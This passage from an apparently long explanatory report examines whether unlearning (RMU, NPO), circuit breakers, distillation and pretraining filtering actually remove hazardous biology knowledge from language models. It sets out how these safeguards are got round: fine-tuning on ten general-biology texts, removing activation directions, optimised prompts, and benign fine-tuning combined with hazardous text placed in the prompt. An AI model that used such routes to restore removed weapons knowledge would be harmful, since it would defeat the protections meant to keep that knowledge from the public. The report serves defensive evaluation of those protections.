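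A public exam on weapons could itself spread dangerous information, so WMDP tests proxy knowledge, meaning precursors, neighbors and components of the hazardous knowledge. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and the researchers removed any that an expert considered sensitive. They then used 122 of the removed biology questions to check whether the public ones were a fair substitute. Both before and after unlearning, Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on the two sets.

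That supports the proxy, at least for questions of this form. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since it may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan. Li and colleagues regard a low score as better evidence that a model isn't dangerous, because a model without the knowledge probably can't help much. But this holds only if the low score means the knowledge is gone.

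### Scrambling the activations

RMU uses two collections of text and a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. The forget set covers the hazardous subject, and for biology it consists of the research papers on which the WMDP questions are based. The retain set represents everything the model should still know, and Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles for it.

Let $M(t)$ be the activations of the model in training at one chosen layer for token $t$, and $M_0(t)$ those of the frozen copy. Let $u$ be a random vector of length 1, which stays the same throughout, and $c$ a number that makes it large. For a text $x$ with $L_x$ tokens, the two parts of the loss are

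$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\Big],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M(t) - M_0(t) \rVert^2\Big],$$

and training minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$.

The forget loss pushes the activations on hazardous text towards one large, meaningless vector, so the later layers can't compute an answer from them. The retain loss keeps the activations on other text where they were. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two losses. RMU changes the weights of only three layers, which saves memory on large models.

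The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. MMLU, the general exam, shows how much other knowledge the model lost.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The WMDP scores fell most of the way to chance, and the models lost only one or two points on MMLU. Three older unlearning methods left more of the hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B and lowered its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points.

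The loss on MMLU overall is small, but losses in neighboring subjects are larger. An appendix reports results for CUT, a version of the method, which left Zephyr-7B's college biology score almost unchanged but lowered its virology score from 52.4 to 22.9 percent, slightly below chance. When Li and colleagues tried CUT on law, a harmless subject, the model's score on jurisprudence, which they had wanted to keep, fell from 71.3 to 32.4 percent. They did not apply RMU to chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. They suggest giving the original model to approved users with a legitimate need.

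Honest customers may notice the damage from unlearning even when they ask about other topics. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single token from the forget set in an otherwise harmless question can make an unlearned model misbehave. A vaccine company's prompts would contain such tokens all the time. The paper compares the effect to a backdoor, in which a hidden trigger switches a model's behavior, and proposes adding random noise as a remedy.

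Li and colleagues found some evidence that RMU did more than hide the knowledge. Linear probes trained on the unlearned model's activations picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for adversarial prompts also failed on the two questions they tried, although it had quickly succeeded on the original model.

They still suspected that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes so few layers. When they fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B on cybersecurity text, its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions recovered. That result is ambiguous, because the text might have taught the model the answers again. Testing whether the knowledge had been there all along requires fine-tuning on data that doesn't contain the answers.

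### Ten texts on general biology

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, did this with Zephyr-7B. They compared RMU with negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that trains a model to make certain answers less likely, and with refusal training on the same hazardous subjects. To count knowledge that a model has even when it refuses to answer, they ignored its written response and took whichever of the four options it gave the highest probability as its answer.

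The original model answered 64.4 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly and scored 58.1 percent on MMLU. The table shows the results for each protected version.

| Safeguard | WMDP biology with the safeguard | After 5 examples on the hazardous subject | After 10 examples from general biology | MMLU with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
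| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% | 49.7% |

After fine-tuning on ten general-biology examples, the RMU model regained 92 percent of the accuracy it had lost, compared with 80 percent for refusal training and 66 percent for NPO. By this measure, RMU withstood fine-tuning no better than refusal training, which it was supposed to improve on. NPO held up best but lowered the model's MMLU score by six points. After fine-tuning on 1,000 general-biology examples, all three models regained all the accuracy they had lost.

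Łucki and colleagues call the ten examples "unrelated". The examples came from WMDP's collection of general biology papers, which excludes the papers in the forget set, so they were about biology but had nothing to do with weapons. The result is therefore less surprising than it would be with ten recipes, but it is just as much of a problem for a provider.

The rise from 29.9 to 61.6 percent on 1,273 questions is about 400 more correct answers. Ten examples could hardly have contained that many answers even if they had been about the hazardous subject, and the researchers had chosen them to contain none, so the knowledge must have been in the weights already.

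Another experiment, which involved no training, supports this. When Łucki and colleagues removed certain directions from the RMU model's activations, it scored 64.7 percent, slightly more than the original. A hosted customer can't do this, because it requires interfering with the model's internal computation. But it is even stronger evidence about what the weights contain than the fine-tuning result, because the model had learned nothing new.

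A simplified picture helps explain how harmless data can have such an effect. Suppose RMU has taught the early layers to recognize hazardous text, and let $g(t)$, between 0 and 1, be how strongly they react to token $t$. The activation after unlearning is then roughly

$$M(t) \approx \big(1 - g(t)\big)\,M_0(t) + g(t)\,c\,u .$$

The original activation $M_0(t)$ is still in the formula, and the later layers that use it have not changed. Text about general biology probably sets off the reaction a little, which makes the model worse at predicting that text, so fine-tuning on it reduces $g$. Because RMU pushes all hazardous text towards the same vector, a change that weakens the reaction for one passage can weaken it for the rest. RMU would then have added a wrapper much like those Jain and colleagues found in their small models.

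A forget set on a dangerous subject usually also contains harmless, publicly available knowledge. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) shows that if a customer trains the model on the harmless part, the rest may come back too. In the paper's simplified example with two keywords, the more strongly they are correlated in the data, the easier it is to recover both by retraining on only one. The paper also notes that an attacker doesn't need the weights for this if the provider offers a fine-tuning API.

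### A test for hidden knowledge

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this reasoning into a general test. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has truly removed the answer, the model's final weights should look no different from those of a model that had originally learned the other year. In symbols, let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after pretraining and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

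$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0,$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They collect 785 facts that are as unrelated to one another as possible and apply the unlearning method to all of them. They then fine-tune the unlearned model on 628 of the facts ($T$) and test it on the other 157 ($V$).

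Because the facts are independent, learning those in $T$ doesn't help the model with those in $V$. For example, you can't work out the year Pac-Man came out from the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain. If the model does well on $V$ after training on $T$, the unlearning must have left the answers in the model, and training on $T$ only made it produce them again.

Older tests measured how quickly a model relearned the same facts it had unlearned. Fast relearning suggests that the model still held the knowledge, but it's hard to decide what counts as fast, since any model can learn a fact from seeing it. When the facts used for retraining are separate from those used for testing, the researchers can train for much longer without revealing the test answers, and they can use chance accuracy as the baseline.

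They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with RMU and two other methods. One of these, gradient difference, reverses ordinary training on the forget set while continuing it on the retain set. The other trains the model on wrong answers. The facts came from three sources: dates of 20th-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicates. Deeb and Roger measured success as

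$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for all three methods and all three kinds of fact when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 percent.

The rate slightly overstates the recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70 percent, a rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 62 percent after relearning. Guessing alone would score 25 percent, and if we subtract that from both scores, the model would still have recovered about 81 percent of its knowledge.

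Stronger unlearning didn't prevent relearning. In one series of runs on the historical dates, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent, which makes a model useless. Training on $T$ still brought back most of the dates in $V$.

Two further experiments checked the test. In the first, the researchers invented names and birth years that the model had never seen, and trained it on the ones in $T$. Its best score on $V$ was 31.2 percent, not far above chance, so $T$ teaches very little about $V$. In the second, they built a model that they knew had hidden knowledge. They taught it the birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, then ran the unlearning with the first half frozen. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 percent, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Training on $T$ raised accuracy back to 83 percent,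 as it should if the test works.

The one exception also involved the birthdays. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them in the usual way, RMU's recovery rate was high again, but the other two methods stayed below 35 percent. For a model that knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 25 percent. They suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial than knowledge from pretraining and so easier to remove. Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts they have just taught a model, and such tests may make a method look more robust than it is. The hazardous knowledge that providers worry about mostly comes from pretraining.

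A method can also pass the test without removing any facts. If it hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not uncover the others. The test is also limited to facts that are independent of one another, so it doesn't work for a skill such as programming, which can't be divided into independent parts.

Despite these results, accuracy before any fine-tuning is still a common measure of success. *K-Bench* (2026) observes that unlearning methods that change the weights assume that a model's answers to held-out questions are enough to reveal what it still knows. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents a new method with lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU on Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B. But RMU's own WMDP scores were already close to chance, and they did not predict the effect of fine-tuning on ten biology texts.

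### What a provider can still check

Deeb and Roger's test shows where the knowledge was, but they recovered WMDP facts by training on other WMDP facts, and a good classifier might flag a file full of those. A customer who uploads the ten general biology examples is more worrying, because they contain no hazardous knowledge, disguised text or harmful requests for training-data screening to flag. OpenAI accepts files with as few as ten examples.

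If the provider relied on RMU, a customer could also restore the hazardous knowledge without wanting it or even noticing. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own biology papers would be uploading much the same kind of text, probably in far larger amounts. The experiments used small open models rather than a commercial service, but hosted fine-tuning also trains the model on the customer's text, and there is no obvious reason why it would leave the unlearning intact.

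Testing the finished model would work better. On 1,273 questions, a score near 30 percent has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{1273}} \approx 1.3 \text{ percentage points},$$

so a provider could hardly overlook a rise of 30 points. The trouble is what to do next. If ordinary biology data regularly restores the knowledge, the test will fail one honest laboratory after another. Blocking them all would amount to not offering fine-tuning to biologists.

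Li and colleagues designed RMU for closed models and did not claim that it would survive later fine-tuning, since a provider can always unlearn immediately before serving the model. In hosted fine-tuning, the provider would run RMU after the customer's training, so the customer's file can't undo the unlearning.

This is a reasonable proposal, and RMU's small number of trained layers would help keep it affordable. But the provider would have to unlearn and retest every customized model, and do so again whenever the customer trained it further. Unlearning could also damage the customization the customer paid for. A retain set of Wikipedia articles protects general knowledge but not a laboratory's specialty, and RMU does the most harm in subjects close to the forget set. The provider could add the customer's file to the retain set, but a malicious customer could then influence what the model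 keeps.

The knowledge would also still be in the weights. Łucki and colleagues found prompts that raised the RMU model's score to 53.9 percent without any fine-tuning. Finding those prompts required access to the model's internals, which a hosted customer doesn't have, so the danger is smaller than with open weights. But a provider who unlearns last still needs a classifier gate on prompts and answers.

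### Distillation after unlearning

Some researchers have tried to make unlearning withstand fine-tuning, for example by training a model so that harmful fine-tuning works badly on it. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, and after a more extensive search for training settings they recovered as much as they did by fine-tuning the original model. Łucki and colleagues say that another, TAR, prevents some fine-tuning attacks but has no effect on others. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) similarly concludes that defenses against tampering "can be easily undone". The team behind it released 64 models to help others find out what separates weak removal from robust removal.

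Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) propose a more promising approach based on distillation in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They first tested an ideal form of unlearning, in which a model learns to imitate another model that never saw the unwanted information. Even then, a few steps of fine-tuning restored the old capability.

They then changed the starting point. Instead of correcting the old model, they trained a new one with random weights to imitate the outputs of an unlearned model. The new model acquired the wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones. The reason is easy to see from the usual goal of distillation, which is to minimize

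$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. The formula uses the teacher's predictions but not its weights, so knowledge that never shows in those predictions cannot reach a student trained from scratch. Ordinary unlearning is therefore sufficient for the teacher, even though it hides knowledge without removing it, provided the knowledge stays hidden on all the text used for distillation.

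Training a large model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also propose a compromise, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO). The developer unlearns the knowledge, partly corrupts a copy of the model by adding random noise to its weights, and trains the copy to imitate the uncorrupted version. The noise is meant to destroy what the unlearning only hid, and the distillation repairs the useful abilities that the noise also damaged. More noise should destroy more of the hidden knowledge but leave more to repair.

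Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. That is a relative claim, and a provider would want to know how many examples or tokens it takes to undo the unlearning. Training on 1,000 general-biology examples completely undid both of the older methods, RMU and NPO. A distilled model should withstand at least that many, since honest biology customers would routinely use more.

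For hosted fine-tuning, distillation has a practical advantage over unlearning after each job because the developer does it once, to the base model, and every customer's model inherits the result. Many developers already distill large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and for those smaller models they would only have to add an unlearning step first. For a developer's largest model, distillation would be an extra expense.

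Evaluating a distilled model also still requires a good comparison. The traditional standard for unlearning is that the result should be indistinguishable from a model that never saw the data. By that standard, fine-tuning on a customer's file should restore hazardous knowledge to a distilled model no faster than it would teach that knowledge to a model pretrained without the hazardous text. Someone has to pay to pretrain that second model.

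## Deep Ignorance: models trained without the hazardous text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several such models on text from which they had removed documents about dangerous biology, and one on the unfiltered text for comparison. The team came from EleutherAI (a nonprofit research lab), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and had a computing budget of $476,000 for pretraining. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on scientific papers about the removed subject. After 305 million tokens, these models still did worse on WMDP's biology questions than the unfiltered one.

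### A keyword list, then a classifier

The training text consisted of about 500 million documents, and running a large language model on all of them would have been far too expensive. The filter therefore starts with a simple text search for a list of keywords.

The researchers made the list by using a language model to extract scientific terms from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, which RMU also uses. A second pass dropped terms without a clear link to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40 percent of its occurrences were in forget-set papers rather than general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91 percent of the total, stay in the training data.

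The rest can go to ModernBERT, a small text classifier that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labeled documents. Most of the expert-labeled documents were scientific papers, so another model rewrote many of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognize the subject in other kinds of text. ModernBERT reads a long document in chunks, and the filter removes the document if any chunk scores above a threshold.

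The keyword list misses little but flags a lot of harmless text. In a test on labeled papers and web pages, it caught 98 percent of the documents on the hazardous subject, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were about that subject. The test was harder than ordinary web text because it contained many general biology papers and web pages that the list had already flagged. The classifier can let harmless documents back in, but the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they set its threshold for removal at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

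If a model has $P$ weights and trains on $D$ tokens, filtering adds this share to the training compute:

$$\frac{F + kD}{8.32\,PD}$$

$F$ is the one-off computation needed to build the filter, $k$ is the computation needed to run it on each token, and 8.32 is the number of operations per weight and token in the researchers' own training runs. For the most computationally expensive version of the filter, the share was 0.83 percent, and about 70 percent of that came from building the filter. Neither $F$ nor $k$ depends on the size of the model, so the share should shrink as models grow. The computation required is therefore hardly a reason for a large developer to leave out such a filter.

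### The models and the exam

Each model has 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion made up an annealing stage, in which developers add more high-quality and specialist text. The researchers included a lot of scientific text in this stage so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology for filtering to make a difference.

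The strong filter uses only the keyword list and removes every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents. The weak filter treats the pretraining text the same way, but in the annealing stage it removes only documents that ModernBERT also flags, which were 4.96 percent of the annealing documents. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

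O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP's biology questions, but first had to deal with a flaw in the test. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Three larger language models scored between 50 and 55 percent when they saw the four answers but not the question. A model can therefore score well above chance without knowing much biology, which would make a filter look less effective than it is.

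The researchers made two stricter versions. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. For the second, they gave the model only the question, measured the probability it assigned to each of the four answers separately, corrected for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. This doesn't work for questions with answers like "both A and D", so they dropped those, which left 1,076.

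The table gives the percentage of correct answers before any fine-tuning.

| Model | All WMDP biology questions | Pruned questions | No options shown | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when they were shown no answer options, but on the pruned questions they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the same experiments, describes the filtered scores as near chance, which understates the scores on the pruned questions.

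The remaining lead could come from hazardous knowledge that the filter missed, related biology that it deliberately kept, or clues that survived the pruning. One failed experiment suggests that clues matter. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the forget-set papers with false information, hoping that training on them would further reduce the filtered models' knowledge. The training often raised the models' scores instead. False biology shouldn't teach a model true answers, so they suspect that the biological vocabulary made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

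Deep Ignorance also tested whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. The unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one were both trained on 35 million tokens of such questions, after any questions the keyword list flagged had been removed. Both models gained about two points on the pruned test questions, so the gap between them stayed the same.

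Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. The weakly filtered model had a higher average score on four general tests than the unfiltered one, but most of that gain came from one test whose scores varied a lot between training runs.

It is less clear how much less useful filtering makes a model for biologists. The researchers tested school and college biology separately but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. A published sample of the keyword list includes "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "microcephaly". A company that develops vaccines would probably find a filtered model less useful, and the general tests would not show this.

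### Circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, the method for already-trained models that had resisted tampering best in earlier tests. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as an alternative to refusal training. The method changes the activations a model computes when it starts to produce harmful content, so that the model can't continue sensibly.

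Let $h_0(x)$ be the original model's activations for a text $x$, and $h(x)$ those of the model in training. At each step, training draws a harmful text $x_s$ and a harmless text $x_r$ and reduces

$$c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_0(x_s),\, h(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\lVert h_0(x_r) - h(x_r)\rVert .$$

The cosine is 1 when the new activations point in the same direction as the old ones and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so the first term stops having an effect once the angle reaches 90 degrees. The second term does the same job as RMU's retain loss. During training, $c_s$ falls by half while $c_r$ rises from zero to the same final value.

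RMU pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector, whereas circuit breaking only pushes them away from their original direction. Zou and colleagues found that circuit breaking gave a better balance between robustness and general ability, without the careful tuning that RMU's large constant requires. On one version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, it cut the average success rate across nine kinds of attack and one test without an attack from 38.1 to 3.8 percent. All the attacks worked through the model's inputs or activations, and none involved fine-tuning.

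Circuit breaking trains an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged, so it could share RMU's weakness of leaving the knowledge in the model. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to their unfiltered model, both alone and together with training that disturbs the model's activations to make it more robust. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering, slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on questions without answer options.

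### What fine-tuning brought back

In the harshest test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the forget set, the papers on which the WMDP questions are based. Training ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, or two passes through the papers. Every model's score rose. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little training, while the filtered models were still noticeably below it at the end.

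This is far more training than earlier safeguards withstood. RMU lost most of its effect after fine-tuning on ten general biology texts. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over methods applied after pretraining.

10,000 steps is where the researchers stopped, not where the filter failed, and the models may have learned some of the missing material before then. EleutherAI counts a filtered model as tamper-resistant if its score stays below the unfiltered model's, so a model could regain much of the missing knowledge and still qualify. The researchers use "resistance" rather than "robustness" in their blog post because they expect that enough good data would overcome the filter. However, some of the rise in scores may reflect better use of clues in the questions, as with the false biology, in which case the models relearned less than their scores suggest.

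In the second test, which used benign fine-tuning, the researchers repeated the procedure with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. The filtered models' scores on the hazardous subject did not improve. This is expected if the knowledge was never in the weights, because fine-tuning then has nothing to uncover, and encyclopedia articles on other subjects don't teach it.

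Circuit breaking failed quickly under the same benign training. This is worse for a hosted service than RMU's failure on ten biology texts, because those texts came from a subject close to the hazardous material. A provider that relied on circuit breaking might lose the safeguard whenever a customer fine-tuned a model on enough ordinary prose.

O'Brien and colleagues did not test a file like a biology company's, which would fall between WikiText and the forget set. General biology papers can teach a filtered model only what they contain, so they should restore much less knowledge than they did for RMU. But the filtered models kept some of their above-chance accuracy on the pruned questions, and if some of that accuracy comes from hidden knowledge, related text could strengthen it. A provider with customers in biology would want to run this test before relying on the filter.

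Others have also used the released models to check the reasoning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that removing information from a model does not by itself guarantee that it will resist fine-tuning.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

A model can use a fact that was missing from its training data if the prompt contains it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of forget-set papers. In the "closed-book" version, the tested model gets only the question. In the "open-book" version, it also gets the abstract, which contains the answer.

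The filtered models scored close to chance when they had to answer from memory, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant text was included in the prompt. Filtering had removed their knowledge of the subject. They could still understand text about it because that ability comes from the rest of the training data.

Circuit breaking helps here because it reacts to the subject wherever the information comes from. Models that combined it with filtering resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract. The combination also held up better against some attacks through prompts and activations. But none of the tested defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt.

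This combination doesn't require unusual effort in hosted fine-tuning, since the WikiText result suggests that ordinary training can disable circuit breaking. The filtered model can then use whatever text its user provides. The provider could reapply circuit breaking after each job, as Li and colleagues suggested for RMU, but this would have the same drawbacks.

In defense of filtering, Deep Ignorance reasonably argues that anyone who can find the hazardous text with a search tool could have found it without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a difficult paper, where a beginner may need explanations and answers to follow-up questions.

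The provider of a closed model can at least screen the supplied text with a classifier gate and decide whether the model may search the web. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a provider could keep sensitive biology in a database outside the model and let the model consult it only for trusted users. A vaccine company would then get back much of what the filter had removed, and the provider could withdraw access without retraining the model.

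Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. The researchers tested two smaller models from another team, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one and was more vulnerable to one kind of prompt attack. They suggest that helping with a weapon requires precise facts found in a small share of documents, whereas insults or a willingness to obey harmful requests don't depend on any particular document. A provider would therefore still have to test a customized model for harassment, self-harm and most of the other categories on OpenAI's list.

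### From 6.9 billion weights to the frontier

The models in these experiments are weak by commercial standards. The unfiltered one answered 52.8 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 72.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments. Their models handle only text and had no training as chatbots.

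A larger training set is a problem for any imperfect filter. If it contains $H$ hazardous documents and the filter catches a share $r$ of them, then

$$(1-r)\,H$$

documents get through. At a rate of 98 percent, one in fifty remains. A training set 20 times as large, with the same proportion of hazardous text, would leave 20 times as many, and larger models generally learn more from each document. The 98 percent may also be optimistic for a commercial model. It comes from scientific papers, rewritten versions of them and English web pages, while commercial developers train on many languages.

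A stronger model might also work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Tests of factual knowledge can't rule this out, and the small models were too weak to show it.

Some evidence suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. For the largest model, filtering out whole documents harmed predictions of medical text about as much as cutting training compute to a thirtieth would have. The effect was smaller for smaller models. However, their largest model is only about a quarter the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, and their subject was medicine rather than weapons.

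For frontier models, the main drawback of filtering may be the lost data rather than the compute it takes. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that with enough compute, models did best without quality filtering. Quality filters target poor text rather than hazardous text, but the result suggests that losing the 8 or 9 percent of documents that the strong filter removes would hurt a developer short of data. A more precise filter would reduce this loss.

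I can't give a numerical estimate from the evidence because no public experiment has trained a frontier-sized model on filtered data and then fine-tuned it on the missing subject.

### Good training text as the bottleneck

O'Brien and colleagues wrote mainly about open models, and they acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much of an obstacle in absolute terms. Their run took about 17 hours on two GPUs. Anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can almost certainly continue for thousands more.

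O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part may be getting good text. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP questions and text collections, which cover only proxy knowledge. Text on the real hazard would require rarer expertise and might be much harder to assemble. The WMDP biology text alone must have cost less, since the total also covers the questions and other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a good collection might cost tens of thousands of dollars, and they say nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection affects what a model learns from it.

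The bottleneck should be tighter in hosted fine-tuning, because training-data screening would have little trouble spotting thousands of papers on one dangerous subject.

But an honest virology laboratory might upload a similar file, also to teach the model virology. A screen would either block the laboratory's file or let the laboratory restore the knowledge the developer had removed. The provider would have to decide whether to trust the laboratory with that knowledge and, if it did, guard the resulting model as it would an unfiltered one.

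O'Brien and colleagues recommend filtering as a second layer for closed models in general, because classifiers on prompts will sometimes fail. They also say it could support safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. A developer's claim that a model is unable to help with a weapon is more credible if the model remains unable after determined fine-tuning than if it merely refuses.

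### What developers disclose about their own filters

Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers use basic data filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues cite statements in which Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic say they filter harmful content out of their pretraining data. None of these statements explains precisely what the developer removed, how much, by what method, or how it measured success.

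OpenAI has given one of the more specific accounts of filtering training data. It said it had filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", out of the data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It reused filters from GPT-4o that cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on the same models, adds that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

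In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on data without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first compared several classifiers on documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions, did best but was too expensive to run on the whole training set. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, did nearly as well.

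Chen and colleagues also had Claude check what the small classifier had flagged. This should have made the filter more precise, but the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the artificial test documents were too unlike real training data. A developer therefore can't choose a filter by its classifier score alone and has to train a model to see the filter's effect.

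With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. Anthropic describes this as a reduction of 33 percent, measured against guessing:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

The model kept two thirds of its already small lead over guessing. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes the results as similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*. Both studies found that a filter can lower hazardous knowledge without much harm to other abilities, but Chen and colleagues left tests of fine-tuning to future work. They also did not say whether Anthropic uses the filter for the Claude models it sells.

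There is even less public information about deployed closed models. In the system card for GPT-5, a report published with the model, OpenAI says that it uses its Moderation API and safety classifiers to help keep harmful or sensitive content out of the training data. The only example it gives is explicit material, such as sexual content involving minors. The 2026 card for GPT-5.6 has nearly the same passage, again with no figures and no mention of weapons. OpenAI may well filter out text about weapons, but these passages don't show whether it does.

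Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI, had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*. She told Goldman (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, 2025) that large companies could certainly do this kind of filtering, "and who knows if they do it". She attributed their silence to competition and worries about copyright.

GPT-4o is the most relevant case for hosted fine-tuning because OpenAI let customers fine-tune it. If the filters worked as the gpt-oss statement implies, at least one commercial service has already combined pretraining filtering with classifier gates. But outsiders can't tell how much the filtering contributed without figures on what the filters removed or how customers' fine-tuning changed GPT-4o's knowledge.

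## How many tokens it takes to relearn: DETER and token filtering

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still lagged behind the unfiltered one after 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, so the experiment did not show how much text they needed to catch up. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured that amount for smaller models in *DETER*, using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. A model pretrained on filtered text caught up after 0.10 million tokens of medical papers. Their method, which also trains the model to predict medical text badly, raised this to 2.09 million. Both figures are far below the 305 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance*.

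### Counting tokens until the models match

A language model's loss shows how badly it predicts text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and checked its loss on other PubMed papers after every step. They counted the tokens it took to bring this loss down to that of a model pretrained on unfiltered text:

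$$T = \min\{\,n : L(\theta_n) \le L(\bar\theta)\,\}$$

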